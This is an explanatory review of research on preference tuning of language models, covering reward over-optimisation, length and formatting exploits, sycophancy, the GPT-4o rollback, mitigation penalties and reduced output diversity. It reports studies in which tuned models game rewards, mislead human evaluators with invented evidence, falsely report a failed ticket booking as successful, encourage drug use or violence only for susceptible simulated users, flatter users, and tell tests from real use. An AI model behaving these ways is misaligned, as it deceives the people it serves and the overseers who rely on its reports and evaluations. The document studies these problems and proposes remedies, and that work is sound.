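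Rafailov and colleagues estimated how much of a learned reward reflects length by using length alone to predict the reward implied by a DPO model's probabilities. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. It also explained more when the KL limit was tight. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a tight KL limit could prevent a collapse in quality while making length bias more prominent.

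A penalty on length does not prevent over-optimisation either. When Rafailov and colleagues added one to the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. More generally, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes fixes for a single bias as redirecting optimisation pressure. A rule that required developers to correct only for length could therefore shift the problem to another feature.

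Formatting is one candidate. In the mathematics experiments, models raised the judge's score by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a reward computed by a program, with one part for correctness and one for using the required format. Neither part was easy to exploit alone, but ordinary training still concentrated on the format, which was easier, at the expense of correctness. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy with ordinary training. With their safeguard, it reached 56.2% but followed the format slightly less well.

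Some rewarded habits are more worrying than padding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on several benchmarks. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake, as the next section discusses.

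### When the people judging are wrong

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its rater. They acknowledged that their experiment did not cover a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied the second gap with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

The study used language models with about 7 billion parameters and two tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write and run their own tests. Both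 groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
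|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The evaluators used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they had not simply become lazier. The tuned model's wrong arguments were more consistent and quoted more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

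Several later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that reading. They inspected the code and found that training had cut each story off after 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. Because the reward models also never saw the story, the model could learn to give convincing answers but could not learn to answer correctly.

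Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups, the one with the reward model based on chatbot votes. With the original code, they also saw accuracy fall as the reward rose. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This complicates their claim that missing text fully explains the original finding, because the change of model or prompt evidently mattered too.

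Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

The critics have shown that the reading experiments are poor evidence about well-run RLHF, but they did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that evaluators were any less misled by the original models. The programming experiment is less affected, although the code also truncated about a third of its prompts. The study still supports a narrower warning that, if a reward cannot check the facts, training against it can raise human approval without improving correctness. A regulator should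 therefore not accept higher approval ratings alone as proof that a model has improved.

### Training on feedback from users

Companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. They took a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on the ratings of its latest answers.

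In conversations resembling therapy, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement. The model soon learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so it learned to report a successful booking. Training also made harmful behaviour more common in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

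Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, and described them in the prompt as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to behave well with most users and encourage harm only in the susceptible ones. The same pattern appeared when the prompt did not label anyone as gullible. This can happen because the formula for the ideal tuned model reweights answers separately for each prompt. If a prompt contains clues about who will reward a harmful answer, the best-scoring model uses them. Even if the model misbehaved with every susceptible user, about 98 out of 100 randomly chosen conversations would look normal.

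Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training set. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip.

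These results show what training can produce, but not how often it happens. No real person took part, and the simulated ratings rewarded harm by design. Targeting is also less of a risk with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the critique accepts that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The dispute is over how strongly that incentive affects models trained by standard RLHF with paid raters. A rule aimed at training on user ratings would be easier to justify than one aimed at all human feedback, but the evidence for it would still come from simulations.

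### Countermeasures

The evidence on the KL penalty, the usual safeguard, is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues found a benefit from the penalty even though they also stopped each run early. Lambert notes that many other safeguards are used in one model and dropped from the next, which makes it hard to write a lasting best practice into a rule.

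Gao and colleagues also considered collecting fresh ratings during training and refitting the reward model. If a developer does this in k equal steps, and the constants stay the same, their curve predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, two steps would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k.

Recent proposals try to repair the reward or detect problems during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers methods that compress extreme rewards and indicators of when to stop. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a sound part and an exploited part, then either training on the sound part alone or penalising or capping the exploited part.

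Ackermann and colleagues offer some of the most detailed results, for a method called gradient regularisation. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the model or its answers changes the score a great deal. Their training objective penalises steepness instead of distance from the reference model:

average reward − γ × (steepness of the reward)²

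Steepness is how fast the average reward changes with the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a separate run with a 1-billion-parameter model, steepness and the reward model's error fell together, as the theory predicts.

The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 models. The chat columns show how often GPT-4.1 Nano chose the model's answer over a reference answer. The mathematics columns show accuracy after training on rewards from a language model judge. "Reference resets" means periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with the current version of the model being trained.

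| Safeguard | Chat, 0.5B | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation came first in every column. Its advantage over the KL penalty was under 2 points in the two smaller chat models and 12 or more in mathematics. It also adds little computing time. In one mathematics experiment, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. However, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the chat preferences and the final verdicts, so the chat results do not show that people would prefer the answers. They also do not show that the method would work in models hundreds of times larger.

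The method also has a limit that greater scale would not remove. It steers training towards regions where the reward model matches its raters' judgments, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat region of the reward can still be wrong. If raters consistently approve of a persuasive falsehood, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will reward it too. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

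## Sycophancy, the best-studied effect

Researchers have studied sycophancy at every step of preference tuning, from raters' choices to the reward models fitted to those choices and the behaviour of the tuned models. Raters slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, reward models can learn that preference, and optimisation can strengthen it. But the size of the preference, and sometimes its direction, depends on the raters, the reward model and the user's request.

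### What raters and reward models favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on open-ended tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer cut Llama 2's accuracy by as much as 27%. The developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so these tests alone could not show whether the feedback caused the sycophancy.

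To look for a cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

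No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% has a reward lead of 0.24.

Sharma and colleagues also compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also gave no details, so some of the 95% probably reflects how much more polished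 the sycophantic answers were.

Crowd workers who saw the same answers usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and were not playing the mistaken user, so their errors came from failing to spot a convincing falsehood. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not necessarily prevent these errors.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined the preference data. They had an AI grader place answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's verdict on whether agreement with the user was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table compares the answers raters chose with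 those they rejected in three public datasets. The last column is calculated from the other figures and excludes ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

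Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But the 58.8% for hh-rlhf is not far from the 56% that the earlier regression implies, though the regression held other qualities constant and specifically measured agreement with beliefs. The two teams disagree more about what the lean toward agreement means than about its size. Much of the lean appears in cases where the user is right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena.

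The datasets differ on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement most harms the quality of advice. The margin for these claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The Meta team did not train any models on these comparisons. They point out that a model could learn from the valid cases to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with invalid claims too.

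Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the differences arise because people who write a prompt and then rate the answers reward agreement with their own mistakes, which an independent rater might not share. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters rate replies to their own prompts. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and competing models, and no one has tested the conjecture by having prompt writers and independent raters rate answers to the same prompts.

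### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias in the reward changes a model's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let p be the fraction of the reference model's answers that endorse it.

The ideal tuned model multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η × r) and rescales. Comparing the average of A before and after gives

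change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(η × r)) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant from the formula for the ideal tuned model. The covariance, taken over the reference model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted reward. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

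change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(η × r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. When η is small, exp(η × r) is close to 1 + η × r and Z is close to 1, which leaves

change in agreement ≈ η × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the average reward for answers that agree with the user's false belief minus the average reward for answers that correct it. Under weak optimization pressure, sycophancy rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

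Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 point above every correcting answer, and η = 1. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.72). A reference model that agrees 40% of the time moves to 64%, but one that agrees 1% of the time moves only to 2.7%. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second, so tuning has little effect on a model that already corrects the user almost every time.

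That protection weakens as the pressure increases. At η = 4, the same reward gap raises the first model from 40% to 97% and the second from 1% to 36%. Even the lead of 0.24 implied by Sharma and colleagues' regression would raise the first model from 40% to 64% at that pressure.

When pressure is strong, tuning can increase sycophancy even if the average reward gap is negative. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while 10% of agreeing answers score 3 and the other 90% score 0, which makes the gap −0.7. Starting from 40%, agreement falls to 35% at η = 0.5 but rises to 79% at η = 2, because the few high-scoring answers dominate the exponential average. An inspector would therefore need to see the highest scores as well as the averages.

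For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues derived a similar result:

change in agreement = n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹)

U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As n grows, almost all the weight moves to the top-ranked answers. This formula describes the selection procedure exactly, except when scores tie.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the data are unlimited, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer.

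Counting votes can mislead here too. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the reward gap is −0.09. The win rates in the Meta team's table are counts of this kind, so they cannot establish the sign or size of the reward gap.

### Does the prediction hold?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from standard factual quizzes. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a follow-up challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user. They then scored the answers with three open reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

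The reward gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with little difference between the three reward models, so the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model from the one that wrote the scored answers. Sycophancy rose with n where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative, as the theory predicts. They also found that an SFT model with 8 billion parameters was more sycophantic after further training with reinforcement learning.

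The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have produced more confident or encouraging answers, and the researchers did not adjust for length or tone. Some prompts also involve no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue. The reward models were small and public, so the share could be quite different for the ones that large companies use.

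If the gap varies between prompts and between reward models, we should expect mixed results, and researchers have found them. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model and up to 32 draws. The model gave more biased feedback, but it less often accepted users' wrong answers or their misattributions of poems. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to accept misattributions. The two experiments used different starting models and training prompts, so the reward model alone does not determine the outcome. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, which is relevant to the dispute over base models.

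They also changed the reward while keeping the selection method fixed. When they put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation before the reward model scored it, the selected answers were consistently less sycophantic. In a harder test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the most difficult misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth. In many cases, therefore, a truthful answer was available and the reward model ranked it lower.

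In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that two open reward models had opposite effects. Best-of-n with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on human and AI preferences, made feedback on poems more sycophantic as n grew. Best-of-n with the smaller Starling reward model, trained only on AI preferences, made feedback less sycophantic. They suggest that the absence of human ratings or the reward model's small size might explain this decrease, but they did not separate the two. However, a language model that other researchers had tuned against Starling with reinforcement learning was marginally more sycophantic than the model it started from.

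Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that train models on deliberately different rewards. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but for social harmony Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using one judge that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite.

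After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to uphold the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to uphold the value agreed inappropriately more often. The average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at the end, so it might have kept growing with more training. But the researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions to a judge can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

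### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

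OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed on 2 May.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

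Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

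The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which may improve when a model flatters people. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when other measures looked good.

The episode is weak evidence about cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account gives a sycophancy score from before or after the update. A clean experiment would repeat the training without the new feedback signal, changing nothing else. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

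Memory is a plausible contributor. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, including GPT-4o, with no further training. The user-ratings explanation is also credible, because models in simulations by Williams and colleagues learned to please simulated users in harmful ways. The rollback gives a regulator much better evidence that ordinary release tests can miss sycophancy than that a particular training method should be restricted.

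### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

Developers can also correct the reward model instead of changing the raters. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, using about 400 labelled answers. To keep the probe from treating all agreement as sycophancy, they included factual questions on which agreeing counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. In the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of test answers correctly.

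They then subtracted its output from the ordinary reward:

new reward = r − λ × sycophancy score

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose it so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt, so the reward had more influence than the penalty.

In the test, a model gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times, once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user claimed to like the poem, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback in each of the last two cases was more positive than the feedback given without a hint, and the difference between the two rates was the measure of sycophancy. As n rose to 32, best-of-n with the ordinary UltraRM reward increased this difference, while best-of-n with the corrected reward reduced it. The Starling reward model already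 reduced the difference, and the correction reduced it further.

This evidence is promising but limited. The probe's training data included feedback on other poems, so the main test closely resembled that data. The probe also separated sycophantic from other answers on political questions outside its training data. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a language model against the corrected reward, and they left possible harm to its other abilities for later work. Reinforcement learning could also produce answers that please the user without triggering the probe. Outsiders cannot apply the method to most commercial systems, since it requires access to the reward model.

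Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty of the same general form and derive how large it should be. For a prompt with a false belief, they subtract

λ = (1/η) × log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of every agreeing answer, or nothing if this number is negative. In the example with a reward gap of 1, λ is also 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and leaves agreement at 40%. They prove that, of all the models that do not increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary tuning would have produced. In that sense it gives up as little of the benefit of tuning as possible.

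They did not test the penalty in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They also propose a single penalty for all such prompts, since calculating one for each would take too much computation and might not carry over to new questions. Even a perfect penalty would only stop tuning from making sycophancy worse. Yang and colleagues found that SFT models were already highly sycophantic, and a penalty that preserves the reference model's rate would not reduce that sycophancy.

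### Sycophancy in current models

Models now differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with several Claude models near the bottom. The companies do not publish enough about their training to explain the differences, but the low scores are evidence that a commercial assistant need not be very sycophantic, at least on this test.

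Models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, on average with 34.2% of their messages, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to other views. A test of polite, open-minded questions would therefore underestimate how often this happens to the people least likely to notice it.

Context also mattered. Placing a one-paragraph profile matching the user just before the message raised the rate by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so added text alone does not explain the effect. The profiles and users were synthetic, and the researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. Still, it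 shows that a test without stored information about the user can miss some of the behaviour of a product with memory, and a rule on preference tuning would not cover that behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 also produced statements that it was being evaluated more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour from this, but a model that can recognise a sycophancy test might be less sycophantic on it than in ordinary conversations.

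### What the word should cover

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what sycophancy is. Shapira and colleagues count only the endorsement of a false belief. Sharma and colleagues define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, so a change in the tone of feedback can count even if every statement is true. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes excessive emotional validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count inappropriate agreement, whether it concerns facts, moral claims or people's judgements of themselves.

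Suppose a user writes, "I'm resigning tomorrow with nothing else lined up, and I know it's the right decision", and the model praises her courage. The narrow definition would probably not count the reply as sycophantic, because she has not made a clearly false factual claim, but a benchmark for excessive validation might. Under the Meta team's definition, the verdict would depend on someone's judgment of whether the context called for a warning.

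Legislators who write rules on flattery also have to choose between a narrow and a broad definition. The narrow one is easier to enforce because an inspector can compare answers with known facts. But it would miss much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, since a model can fuel anger or encourage an impulsive decision without saying anything false. A broader definition would cover those replies but lead to more disputed judgements. Even the three Meta researchers who labelled the examples used to check their grader had to discuss conflicting cases before settling their labels.

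Counting agreement alone creates a further problem, because a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader therefore has a separate category for strongly challenging a valid claim, and Anthropic's measure of "wet blanket" replies partly overlaps with it. An outcome rule that limited sycophancy but not unwarranted disagreement would give developers a reason to make their models disagree with users needlessly.

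## Effects on variety, accuracy, confidence and values

Developers use preference tuning because people prefer the resulting answers. Comparisons of models at different training stages confirm that benefit. They also show that the answers become less varied, a finding that is almost as well established. There is less evidence about the effects on truthfulness, confidence and political values, and some of it conflicts.

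### Rated quality and unfamiliar requests

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-n and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they tested another team's models on familiar instructions, a broader public collection, and requests with several linked steps, such as one for a history of the Cold War, its outcome and its significance today. They used GPT-4 to judge each answer against a reference answer.

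RLHF beat SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 was better than RLHF at summarising but worse at following instructions. Kirk and colleagues also measured how much quality each model lost when the inputs changed, because a model can be better on every test set without coping better with unfamiliar inputs. All three versions lost about the same amount on news articles. RLHF lost clearly less than SFT only on the multi-step requests, the hardest of the unfamiliar instructions.

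The news result also depends on an AI judge. In a small check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and preferred the SFT summary to the reference 8% of the time. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The human judgements therefore do not confirm a benefit from RLHF, though fifty per model are too few to rule one out.

Higher rated quality is one of the best-supported effects of preference tuning. OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though these comparisons include the effect of SFT. Olmo 3's chat quality also jumped after DPO. The evidence for a special advantage on unfamiliar inputs is moderate, since it comes mainly from one difficult test.

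### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also had each model summarise the same post 16 times. With the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, a measure of distinct words and phrases fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF, and a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.45 to 0.06. The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were therefore nearly the same, although its summaries of different posts scored as high on both measures as the SFT model's.

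That consistency may be welcome in summaries. In instruction following, the team saw no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspected that their measures did not suit long answers. When they raised the KL penalty to preserve variety, variety fell further, and quality generally fell too. Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, a higher penalty should preserve more variety, so some of the loss probably comes from how the training algorithm behaves in practice. A regulator could not assume that a cap on KL divergence would protect variety.

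How much of the loss of variety happens during preference tuning depends on the data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much outputs differed in meaning across 15 tasks at each post-training stage of three versions of Olmo 3 7B. Think is the reasoning version, and its SFT data came from two teacher models. Instruct started from the Think SFT checkpoint and was then trained on broader data. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

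| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left, % of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in Instruct and very little of it in Think, where SFT had already removed most of the variety. Instruct's SFT stage restored some of the variety lost in Think's SFT stage. This fits a finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

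Some of the loss of variety comes from models making fewer mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%, although both nearly always found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. To separate this effect from other loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. They found that 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions and 38% on a programming test.

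In creative writing, where no answer is incorrect, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The Think model's stories used far more varied wording than the base model's but were more alike in meaning, so an inspector who counted distinct phrases would have recorded an increase in variety.

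*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports an apparent exception. It counts answers as different only if the difference matters for the task. By this measure, further preference tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not reduce variety, and sometimes increased it. But that model had already been trained as an assistant, and that training may have removed most of the variety it could lose.

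### Raters' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss of variety to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar, easily processed text. To test whether raters reward it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the public HelpSteer dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, but they tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

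Suppose the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = true quality + α × log p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(η × true quality), where γ = 1 + αη

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so tuning just raises each probability to the power γ and rescales. Suppose a reference model produces one coffee joke 40% of the time and six equally good ones 10% of the time each. With α = 0.5, tuning raises the first joke's share to 57% at η = 1 and 91% at η = 4, even though no rater thought it was the funniest.

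Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the formula requires a value for the log-probability of the whole answer. Also, answers matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good judgement.

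Tuning reduced the variety of a model's output but did not erase it. The variety of Tülu 3 70B's poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. It rose to about 30% when the researchers asked the DPO model for several poems with a probability for each. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes from other models 1.83 with ordinary prompts and 3.01 with prompts that asked for several jokes with probabilities.

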